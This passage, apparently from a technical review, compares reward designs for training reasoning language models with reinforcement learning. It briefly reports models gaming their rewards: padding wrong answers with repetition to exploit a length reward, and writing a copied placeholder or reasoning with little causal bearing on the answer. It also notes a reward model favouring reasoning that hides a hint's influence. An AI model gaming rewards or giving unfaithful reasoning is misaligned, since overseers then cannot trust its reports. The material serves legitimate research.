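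The training used groups of only four responses, which makes ties common. At a solve rate of 10%, all four responses fail 66% of the time, and at 90%, all four succeed 66% of the time. The process scores can break both kinds of tie. Salimi and colleagues follow one example through training. The model chose the right answer at all three points they show, while its reasoning went from covering none of three details to covering all of them. A correctness reward would have scored the three responses equally.

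The judge complicates the comparison because it is much larger than the models being trained and reads their reasoning. The full-reward run therefore received guidance from a stronger model, while the correctness-only run did not. The study shows that this guidance helped, but a judge no better than the model being trained might not have.

### A trace reward that pays only for correct answers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* that rewarding correctness alone worked less well than a richer reward and made the model worse at one kind of task. They pretrained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on invented stories about family relations and objects changing hands. They then trained it with GRPO on four kinds of reasoning, using six responses per question. In the abductive tasks, the model had to recover an event or fact missing from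 the story.

Their reward compares both the answer and the written reasoning, or trace, with references. If A is 1 for a matching answer, P is 1 for a fully matching trace, and λ is the weight on the trace, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda P + (1-\lambda) & \text{if } A = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } A = 0 \end{cases}$$

They tried six values of λ from 0 to 1 on two mixtures of training data. With λ at 0, the model was rewarded only for the outcome, and its abductive performance fell below that of the pretrained model on both mixtures. Raising λ to 0.2 was enough to restore it. Performance on deductive tasks, which follow events forward, improved most at 0.8.

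The trace term in this result separates correct answers with matching traces from correct answers without them. The term adds nothing when an answer is wrong, so six wrong answers still receive six zeros, and the result is not evidence about failed groups. Suppose all six answers are right and three have matching traces. With λ at 0, there is no update. With λ at 0.2, the rewards are 1 and 0.8, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. A weight of 0.8 gives the same advantages, which may be why a small weight was enough.

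The test also favours the trace reward, because Zhu and colleagues count a solution as correct only if both its answer and its trace match. A model that found more right answers through different steps could score lower. The decline is good evidence that outcome-only training made the model worse at the required reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the model got worse at finding answers. Each setting had a single training run, and Zhu and colleagues warn against treating gaps of a few points as reliable.

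### Keeping answers within the limit

A model that starts well can also lose its training signal partway through. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained both with PPO, a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Responses grew until many hit the limit, and accuracy fell, at times to nearly zero, which left few correct answers to reward.

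Yeo and colleagues replaced this reward with one that also depends on length:

- A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, and a short correct answer earns more than a long one.
- A short wrong answer loses more than a long wrong one, which encourages the model to keep working on problems it can't yet solve.
- A response that reaches the limit receives a separate penalty.

The cosine reward is named for the smooth cosine curve it follows between zero length and the limit. On the fine-tuned Llama model, it kept response length and training accuracy much steadier, and test results improved. A later comparison using the fine-tuned Qwen model leaves out the correctness-only run because that run had collapsed.

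The cosine reward penalized long wrong answers less than short ones, so with enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also tried alternative approaches less often. Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated phrases, which improved test results and shortened the responses. They found that the penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens themselves. They also noticed that when training accuracy was low, the reward pushed the model harder toward long responses, and the model needed a stronger repetition penalty. The cosine reward is therefore easiest to exploit when the model rarely succeeds and most needs help.

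*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a simpler penalty, which falls steadily from 0 to −1 as a response grows from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. This is added to a correctness reward of +1 or −1. A correct response scores 0.5 instead of 1 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at 20,480, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. Unlike with the strict format penalty in SimpleRL-Zoo, a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one.

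The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its techniques one after another:

| Technique added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore truncated responses in the update | 36 |
| Allow larger increases for unlikely tokens | 38 |
| Soft length penalty | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

DAPO's soft penalty added three points, or about one AIME question. The changes were tested in only one order, so the gain might have been different without the earlier ones. When JustRL added a similar penalty in training a small distilled model, accuracy ended up lower than without it. DAPO's first six points came from no longer penalizing truncated responses, which plain GRPO had scored as failures even when their reasoning was sound.

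The largest gain, eight points, came from dynamic sampling, which does not change the reward. It discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's dynamic sampling and looser clipping with a binary correctness reward. Dynamic sampling cannot help the model learn from a question it never solves, but it stops such questions from diluting each update.

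### Other ways to reach a first success

Defenders of correctness-only training can accept the no-signal calculation and still reject the added reward. The calculation shows that the model needs some successes to learn from, but developers can supply them by changing the questions, the prompts, the number of attempts or the starting model.

The simplest remedy is to choose questions that the model can sometimes solve. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the same correctness reward on three sets of about 8,000 problems each. The easy set combined GSM8K with the easiest MATH problems, the medium set covered MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covered levels 3 to 5. Mistral-7B did worse as the training problems got harder, and on the hard set its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved with difficulty and did best on the hard set.

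The solve rates help explain this. Before training, Mistral-7B scored 21.2% on GSM8K and 4.2% on MATH500. If every question in each set were equally hard, about 15% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer on GSM8K, compared with 71% on MATH500. The share would probably be even higher on the hard set, which leaves out the two easiest levels of MATH. A failure caused by unsuitable questions can therefore look like a failure of the reward. In the CEDAR-GRPO experiments, too, the choice of questions mattered more than the process scores. With only a correctness reward, training Qwen3-4B on abductive questions instead of general reasoning questions raised its average by 6.7 points, three times the gain from adding both process scores.

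Hints, such as QuestA's partial solutions, can make a hard question easier without replacing it. In the ten-step example, supplying the first five steps raises the solve rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32, and the share of groups of 16 attempts with at least one success from under 2% to 40%. Hints need written solutions, as AbstRaL's partial credit does, but the reward still depends only on the answer. The model may learn to finish solutions it can't begin, so developers have to test it without the hints.

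Larger groups take more computing but no extra data. Zeng and colleagues found that, after 100 training steps, Mistral-Small-24B's average score was about six points higher with 32 responses per question than with eight. Training with groups of one or four was unstable. But the groups of 32 used four times as many responses per step as the groups of eight, so the comparison doesn't show that larger groups are more efficient. Zhu and colleagues tried groups of 2 to 10 and found no steady improvement with size. When a model solves a question only 0.1% of the time, even a group of 64 will nearly always contain no correct response, so larger groups suit questions that are hard for the model but not almost impossible.

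Supervised examples can raise the solve rate before reinforcement learning begins. When Yeo and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with reinforcement learning, it averaged 41.0% on four benchmarks. When they fine-tuned it on long solutions instead, it averaged 47.3%, and further reinforcement learning with the cosine reward and repetition penalty raised that to 49.7%.

Fine-tuning on the wrong kind of examples can limit what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset before reinforcement learning. Its average score after reinforcement learning was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% with 10 steps and 38.9% with 200. Fine-tuning on short maths solutions also improved the model's initial performance but lowered the best performance it later reached, apparently because it explored less. Yeo and colleagues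 found that Llama-3.1-8B gained little from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on short solutions and considerably more after fine-tuning on long ones.

Supervised examples don't always remove the need for an added reward, either. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on long solutions gave the models plenty of early successes. But it also taught them to write at length, which contributed to their overrunning the length limit when correctness was the only reward.

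### How to separate the two remedies

None of these experiments varies the reward and the solve rate independently, which is what it would take to tell whether an added term helps by supplying the first signal. A direct test would begin by measuring the starting model's solve rate on each question, with several thousand attempts for the hardest ones. Researchers would then take questions with solve rates below 1% and train the model in four ways:

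| | Questions as they are | Hints that raise the solve rate to about 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Correctness and the added term | Run 3 | Run 4 |

Every run would generate the same number of tokens and be repeated with several random seeds. The final test would score only correctness, on new questions without hints.

If the added term helps by supplying a missing signal, it should help a lot on the original questions and very little once hints have made successes common. If it helps equally with and without hints, it must be doing something else, such as conveying information from a reference solution or keeping responses within the limit. If hints with a correctness reward alone work as well as the added term without hints, developers could choose between them on cost.

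Two further runs would test the mechanism more closely. One would apply the added reward only to groups in which every answer is wrong, and the other only to groups with at least one correct answer. If the no-signal argument is right, the first run should keep most of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues' trace reward, which gives no credit for wrong answers, suggests that the second run would do so on some tasks.

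## The case for added rewards to make reasoning readable, short or checkable

Some developers add reward terms for reasons other than accuracy. They want reasoning that people can read, that is short enough to keep token costs down, and that a user or a second model can use to check the answer. Supporters of these terms can accept the evidence that outcome-only training produces accurate models and still favor adding them.

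Supporters of added rewards argue that reasoning becomes harder to read, longer or harder to check when training rewards only correctness, and that an added reward is a good way to prevent this. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek's researchers blame R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese on the base model's training text, which covered many languages but especially those two. The language consistency reward that they added for *DeepSeek-R1* is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

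$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

They added this number directly to the rest of the reward, so a response with 900 of its 1,000 words in the target language earns an extra 0.9. If a correct answer earns 1 and both responses score the same for layout, a wrong response can't score higher than a correct one. They tie only if the wrong response is entirely in the target language and the correct one doesn't use it at all.

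Among correct responses, however, the term can matter a lot. If four of eight correct responses are entirely in English and the other four have 2% of their words in Chinese, GRPO magnifies this small difference, as it does with a small trace reward. The pressure against mixing languages therefore stays strong even when little mixing is left.

To test the effect of the language-consistency reward, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. The model's language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but remained stable with it. Maths performance was comparable in the two runs, while coding performance was slightly worse with the reward.

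Outcome-only training can make a model abandon the user's language altogether. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K. The model's accuracy on the Ukrainian test rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, with nearly all the rest in English. The model solves more problems when it reasons in English, so English responses tend to get positive advantages, which makes English more likely in the next group. A language consistency reward prevented almost all of this drift but reduced the gain in accuracy.

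The drift depends on the model, the language and the difficulty of the questions. The same Llama model kept to Chinese and Japanese when trained in those languages. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on translated GSM8K problems. When the researchers added harder problems, the Korean share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on a Korean version of MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model. Removing the language consistency reward improved accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English, which makes it worse for users who don't read English.

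It is less clear whether mixing languages helps a model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing a model to write in one language lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports the opposite, that language mixing significantly reduces reasoning ability. Neither result shows how much a consistency reward would reduce performance. Banning mixing after training probably hurts more than preventing it during training, because the model has already come to rely on it. And if models mix languages more on harder questions, mixing will correlate with wrong answers even if it doesn't cause them. DeepSeek's ablation is better evidence because it applied the reward during training, and performance fell only slightly.

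Developers can also discourage language mixing without a reward. DeepSeek's researchers excluded very unlikely tokens when generating responses for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, then applied the same exclusions when calculating the update. They found that this combination preserved language consistency. Their recipe also included a language reward, so it doesn't show that the sampling method is enough by itself.

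### Longer answers to easy questions

Responses can keep getting longer after the extra length has stopped helping. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, measure this on questions that a model can already answer. They choose a point in training, collect the questions that the model reliably gets right at that point, and follow the same questions through the rest of the run. The length-scaling tax is

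$$\text{tax} = \frac{L - L^{*}}{L^{*}}$$

where L is the model's current average length on those questions and L* is the shortest average at any point in the run when the model still met the accuracy standard. If the model once needed 800 tokens and now uses 1,000, the tax is 25%.

Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a correctness reward on the same maths problems as JustRL. They defined five sets of easy questions at different points in the first 100 steps. By step 400, the tax was 40–45% on all five sets, though accuracy on them had hardly changed. The responses contained more hesitation, self-checking and repeated phrases. In another run, they trained only on problems that the base model failed at least half the time. The tax rose to 50–58%, with no additional gain in overall accuracy.

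A correctness reward can't fix this, because groups in which every answer is correct produce no update and so don't train the model to stay brief. Hard questions still produce updates, and these change the weights the model also uses for easy ones. Dynamic sampling, the most effective step in the DAPO recipe, may make the problem worse, since it replaces all-correct groups with groups from harder questions.

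In JustRL, He and colleagues saw responses become shorter with no length penalty, which is good evidence that a long-winded distilled model can become more concise on its own. But this doesn't rule out longer responses to easy questions, because the overall average can fall while those responses grow. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained one of JustRL's two starting models with plain GRPO. Its average response fell from 16,531 tokens to 13,054 on AIME 2024 but rose from 5,399 to 7,138 on the easier MATH500. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

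Wan and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. When every response in a group is correct, they train the model to imitate a running average of its own recent versions, which tend to answer more briefly. They use ordinary reinforcement learning for the other groups. In a longer maths run, this cut the tax from 19% to −3.7%, meaning that responses were shorter than the reference, and raised average accuracy from 42.9% to 44.2%. However, the model wrote more on hard questions, and its average response across the whole test grew from 2,124 tokens to 2,257.

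Wan and colleagues compared their method with a length penalty on BrowseComp-Plus, a test for research agents that search for information over several turns:

| Training | Accuracy | Tax on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| With a length penalty | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| With self-distillation | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The penalty almost eliminated the tax but lowered accuracy by seven points, even though it was stricter on easy questions than on hard ones. This is evidence against that penalty more than against length rewards in general, because the effect of length rewards depends heavily on their design.

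### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li, Lou and colleagues argue that many length penalties do damage because developers simply add them to the correctness reward. Such a term pays for brevity even when the answer is wrong. In a group of eight wrong responses, the shortest gets the largest advantage, so the model learns to stop early on problems it can't yet solve. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer:

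$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here Rᵢ is the correctness reward, ℓᵢ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.33 and a group average of 8,000 tokens, a correct response earns 0.86 if it has 4,000 tokens, 0.75 if it has 8,000 and 0.60 if it has 16,000. A wrong response earns 0 at any length. Because the penalty depends on length relative to the group average, the model can still write at length on a question that needs it.

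Li, Lou and colleagues show that when the correctness reward is only 1 or 0, subtracting a penalty has the same effect as multiplying, provided the penalty applies only to correct responses. Multiplying has the advantage when rewards can take values in between, as when a trained model scores the quality of a chat response.

Even GR3 can discourage a correct response. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so if 15 of 16 responses are right, the longest correct one may score below the average. Li, Lou and colleagues therefore use a short trial at the start of training to choose α, looking for the strongest penalty at which a correct response of average length would almost never score below its group's mean. They also discard groups in which every response is correct, where this condition fails unless all the responses are equally long. GR3 therefore doesn't act directly on the groups that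 Wan and colleagues hold responsible for the tax, so any shortening on easy questions has to carry over from groups with at least one wrong response.

It does carry over, as a sweep of penalty strengths on the 1.5-billion-parameter model shows:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
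| Plain GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| GR3, α = 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |
| GR3, α = 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 | 2,838 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| GR3, α = 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
| GR3, α = 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |

Up to a strength of 0.33, the penalty made responses much shorter with no loss of accuracy on these two tests. Increasing it to 0.50 cut only another 458 tokens per AIME response and lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. At 1.00, the model did worse than with plain GRPO on all four maths tests in the study, and slightly worse on MATH500 than before any reinforcement learning. A length reward can therefore shorten responses without reducing accuracy up to a point, after which developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter responses.

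The gains over plain GRPO are surprising for a method meant to save tokens. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that in a shorter response, more of the training signal falls on the steps that matter. Some of the gain may simply come from the model reaching a final answer more often. One of their examples asks which way a skater facing north ends up facing after spinning 2,250 degrees to her right. The model trained with plain GRPO works out several times that this is six full turns and another 90 degrees, but keeps rechecking and never gives a final answer. The GR3 model answers "east". Yang's analysis of JustRL also found that part of an apparent improvement in reasoning came from finishing more often.

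GR3 also shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses, but it did not improve every score. On AIME 2024, GR3 scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens per response, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for plain GRPO. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, GR3 used almost a third fewer tokens than plain GRPO but scored 41.6%, compared with 42.4%.

DeepSeek adjusts its length penalty to suit the model's purpose. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a reduced penalty for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant meant to explore extended reasoning.

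### Reasoning that someone else can check

A model can write a long explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. It can also rely on its reasoning but write it so vaguely that nobody else could follow it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Qinan Yu and colleagues at Stanford University measure these two problems separately.

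Causal importance is the extent to which the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after a certain number of tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record how probable its eventual answer is at that point. They repeat this for every possible cut:

$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all T. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart p_k and p_T are. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, the score is zero and the reasoning made no difference.

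Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning contains enough information for someone else to reach the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

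Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with an outcome-only reward on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

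The researchers suspected that the model could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning in writing, so they trained it again to answer immediately. The two methods worked about equally well on tasks where both scores had ended low, but training with reasoning gave accuracy about 18 percentage points higher on tasks where either score had ended high.

These results don't show that a correctness reward generally makes reasoning less honest or less clear. Causal importance fell on slightly under half the tasks, roughly as expected if the reward had no consistent effect on it. Causal importance and sufficiency both improved reliably on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also improved on the hardest level of the MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome-only training seems to produce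 reasoning that matters when the model needs it to get the answer, so the concern is greatest for tasks the model can answer without it.

Yu and colleagues then added each score to the correctness reward in separate runs. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. In three more runs with different random seeds, final accuracy again stayed about the same for models trained with the causal importance reward, although they learned more slowly at first.

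When training rewards a score, a rise in that score is weak evidence by itself, since the model may have found a trick. For example, a model could raise its sufficiency score by restating the question in its reasoning. To check for this, the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and sufficiency still improved. The reasoning also contained more concrete steps and calculations. Its language was less varied than that of models that had first learned from worked examples, but this seems a minor drawback.

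Those worked examples are the main alternative to an added reward. For eight puzzles on which both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues collected step-by-step explanations from o3-mini, a stronger model. They fine-tuned a model on the explanations, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it with a correctness reward alone. The approximate scores at the end were:

| Worked explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
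|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference. The larger sets also raised final accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%, while the added rewards did not raise it. Where a stronger model can supply good explanations, fine-tuning on a few dozen of them looks like the better first choice. The causal importance reward is more useful where no such model exists, because it needs only the model being trained. The sufficiency reward needs a capable second model for checking.

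Rewarding how reasoning looks can make it a worse guide to what the model does. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that GPT-4o, prompted to act as a reward model, preferred responses that did not mention a hint's influence over responses that did.

Short reasoning can also be harder to check. In the smallest model that Yu and colleagues tested, longer reasoning tended to have higher causal importance and sufficiency. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models by giving weaker models part of their reasoning and measuring how well the weaker models could finish the task. The reasoning of the most accurate models and of the most concise ones helped the weaker models least. For maths and logic problems, this measure also predicted how well a weak model could verify the reasoning. The study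 compares finished models, so it doesn't show how a length penalty would change a given model. But it gives developers a reason to test whether others can still follow a model's reasoning after it has been trained to be brief.

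## The case that the starting model matters more than the reward

Some researchers think that pretraining supplies most of the ability a model shows on a maths test, and that reinforcement learning mainly gets the model to use it. They doubt the assumption behind the arguments so far, that a model improves because of what its reward measures. If they are right, the choice of base model matters more than the choice between a correctness reward and a richer one, and some rewards may look well designed only because almost any reward would have worked. The best-known evidence for this view comes from training models with rewards that carry little or no information about which answers are right.

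### Training on coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. They used GRPO with 16 responses per question and changed only the rule that decided which responses earned 1 and which earned 0. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500 and gained this many percentage points in 300 steps:

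| Reward | Which responses earn 1 | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those that match the most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a probability of one half | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything at all inside an answer box | +13.8 |

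Rewarding responses by coin toss thus produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a rewarded response, so roughly one question in each batch of 64 affects the model. At a probability of zero, the model received no updates and its accuracy did not change.

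Other models responded differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained 15.5 points with the correct-answer reward, while the spurious rewards left its accuracy flat or lowered it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about seven points with either the correct-answer or the majority-vote reward, and lost accuracy with the format, wrong-answer and random rewards. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved even when rewarded for wrong answers.

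The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while the correct-answer reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the model's training data ends, the rewards that used no answer key changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The largest of those gains is little more than one question, and the correct-answer reward had a clear lead.

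### The habit behind much of the gain

Shao and colleagues found that the model wrote more computer code under all of these rewards. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH500 responses. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself, sometimes to many decimal places. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with the random reward raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

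That shift can account for about half of the gain. If responses with and without code had kept their original accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 59.5%, about 10 of the 21 points gained. In Shao and colleagues' own breakdown, averaged over the rewards, 58% of the model's improvement came from questions on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

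They then tried to produce the effect without training. Making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its responses and did worse when it used code, and nearly all of its improvement from training came from questions on which it stopped using code.

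Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, it no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as they had predicted. But the wrong-answer reward with the same restriction still produced its full gain on MATH500. A reward for avoiding repeated text also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, which suggests that they already had several useful habits that training could strengthen. Under the correct-answer reward, unlike the others, the share of responses with code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

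The starting score of 49.4% is a weak baseline. Shao and colleagues tested the starting model with several prompts, including the one used in SimpleRL-Zoo, which gave 63.2%. The best result, 68.8%, came from putting a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before the question. This meaningless text added 19.4 points, almost as many as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the headline gains in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers because they are measured from weak baselines. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the starting model with a better prompt. Compared with the 68.8% score, the random reward's lead is 2 points and the correct-answer reward's lead is just under 10.

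### How noise could push a model in one direction

A random reward should have no average effect under GRPO, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and a coin toss assigns them without regard to what the responses contain. A high share of correct responses among those rewarded does not explain why the random reward worked, since most of the responses it penalised would have been correct too.

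Shao and colleagues propose that the direction comes from clipping. GRPO generates a batch of responses and then makes several updates from it. Let r be the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token in a rewarded response gets no further upward push once r passes 1.2, and a token in a penalised response gets no further downward push once r falls below 0.8. Suppose r has drifted to 1.3. Rewarded responses can no longer raise it, but penalised ones can still lower it, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8 the reverse holds:

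$$\text{average push} \propto \begin{cases} +\mu & r < 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.8 \le r \le 1.2 \\ -\mu & r > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where μ is a positive number. This looks symmetrical, but common tokens can't reach the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward push began, and no probability exceeds 1. It can still fall below 0.68, where the push is upward. A token with a probability of 0.02 meets resistance at 0.024 and at 0.016. Over many updates, tokens that the model already favours should gain probability, and if the model favours writing Python, it will write more.

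To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one, they switched it off in the code. In the other two, they changed batch sizes so that each batch of responses led to only one update, which leaves nothing to clip. None of these runs reliably improved. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the runs with changed batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, and switching clipping off made training so erratic that some random seeds reached high accuracy anyway. Clipping may make the gain more reliable, but a model can evidently get it without clipping. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that, with random rewards, Qwen models can show large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

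Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. They derive an upper limit on how much clipping can change the training objective in one update and conclude that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. The proof alone doesn't settle the question. The constants in their limit grow as the model's least likely token becomes less likely, and a language model gives most of its vocabulary tiny probabilities, so the limit could be very loose in practice. A small bias could also add up over hundreds of updates if it were always in the same direction. Their finding that clipping lowers entropy is easier to accept. Lower entropy makes the model surer of its answers, but that doesn't by itself make the answers better.

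Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. If 12 of the 16 responses in a group are correct, a coin toss rewards two wrong ones on average. If only four are correct, it rewards six wrong ones. A random reward therefore harms a strong model less. This convincingly explains why weak models get worse, but it doesn't explain why strong models improve. The earlier point about penalised responses also still applies, so something else must cause the gains.

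Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, and conclude that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. QwQ is a Qwen model, so the Llama result is the stronger evidence for this, but it conflicts with what Shao and colleagues found for their Llama models. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

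### Problems the model had seen before

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely guess the exact wording of the rest. The table shows how often each model did so:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
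|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.60% | 3.80% |
| AMC, an earlier round of the AIME competition | 42.17% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems from these fragments, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's score on LiveMathBench was only 2%. This is very strong evidence that MATH500 problems, probably with solutions, were in Qwen's pretraining data. It also fits Shao and colleagues' results, where spurious rewards helped on AIME 2024 but hardly at all on AIME 2025.

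Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a solution assigns high probabilities to that solution's tokens, which clipping favours. They find that on newly generated arithmetic, a typical token has a probability nearer 0.5, which gives clipping much less to amplify.

They trained models on such arithmetic to see whether spurious rewards work when there is nothing to remember. A program generated expressions with 5 or 10 operations on whole numbers up to 100 and on fractions, squares and cubes made from those numbers. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on another 300. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its average score passed the starting model's best score in 16 attempts. Random and wrong-answer rewards made training unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded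 on the longer problems. Reversing the reward, so that wrong answers earned more than right ones, quickly ruined the model.

Theory predicts much the same. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which the useful signal in a reward is

$$J = 1 - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{right})$$

The model learns with a perfect verifier (J = 1), drifts when a fair coin decides the reward (J = 0), and collapses when the reward is fully reversed (J = −1). This analysis covers random errors; errors that a model can learn to trigger are a separate danger. The arithmetic results are expected under this analysis, but the gain on MATH500 needs a special explanation.

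The "correct" reward in the arithmetic experiment was not the usual 1 or 0, however. The answers had long decimals, so the model almost never earned a binary reward, and Wu and colleagues found that training with one was unstable. They paid for closeness instead. For a model answer a and a true answer b,

$$R = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

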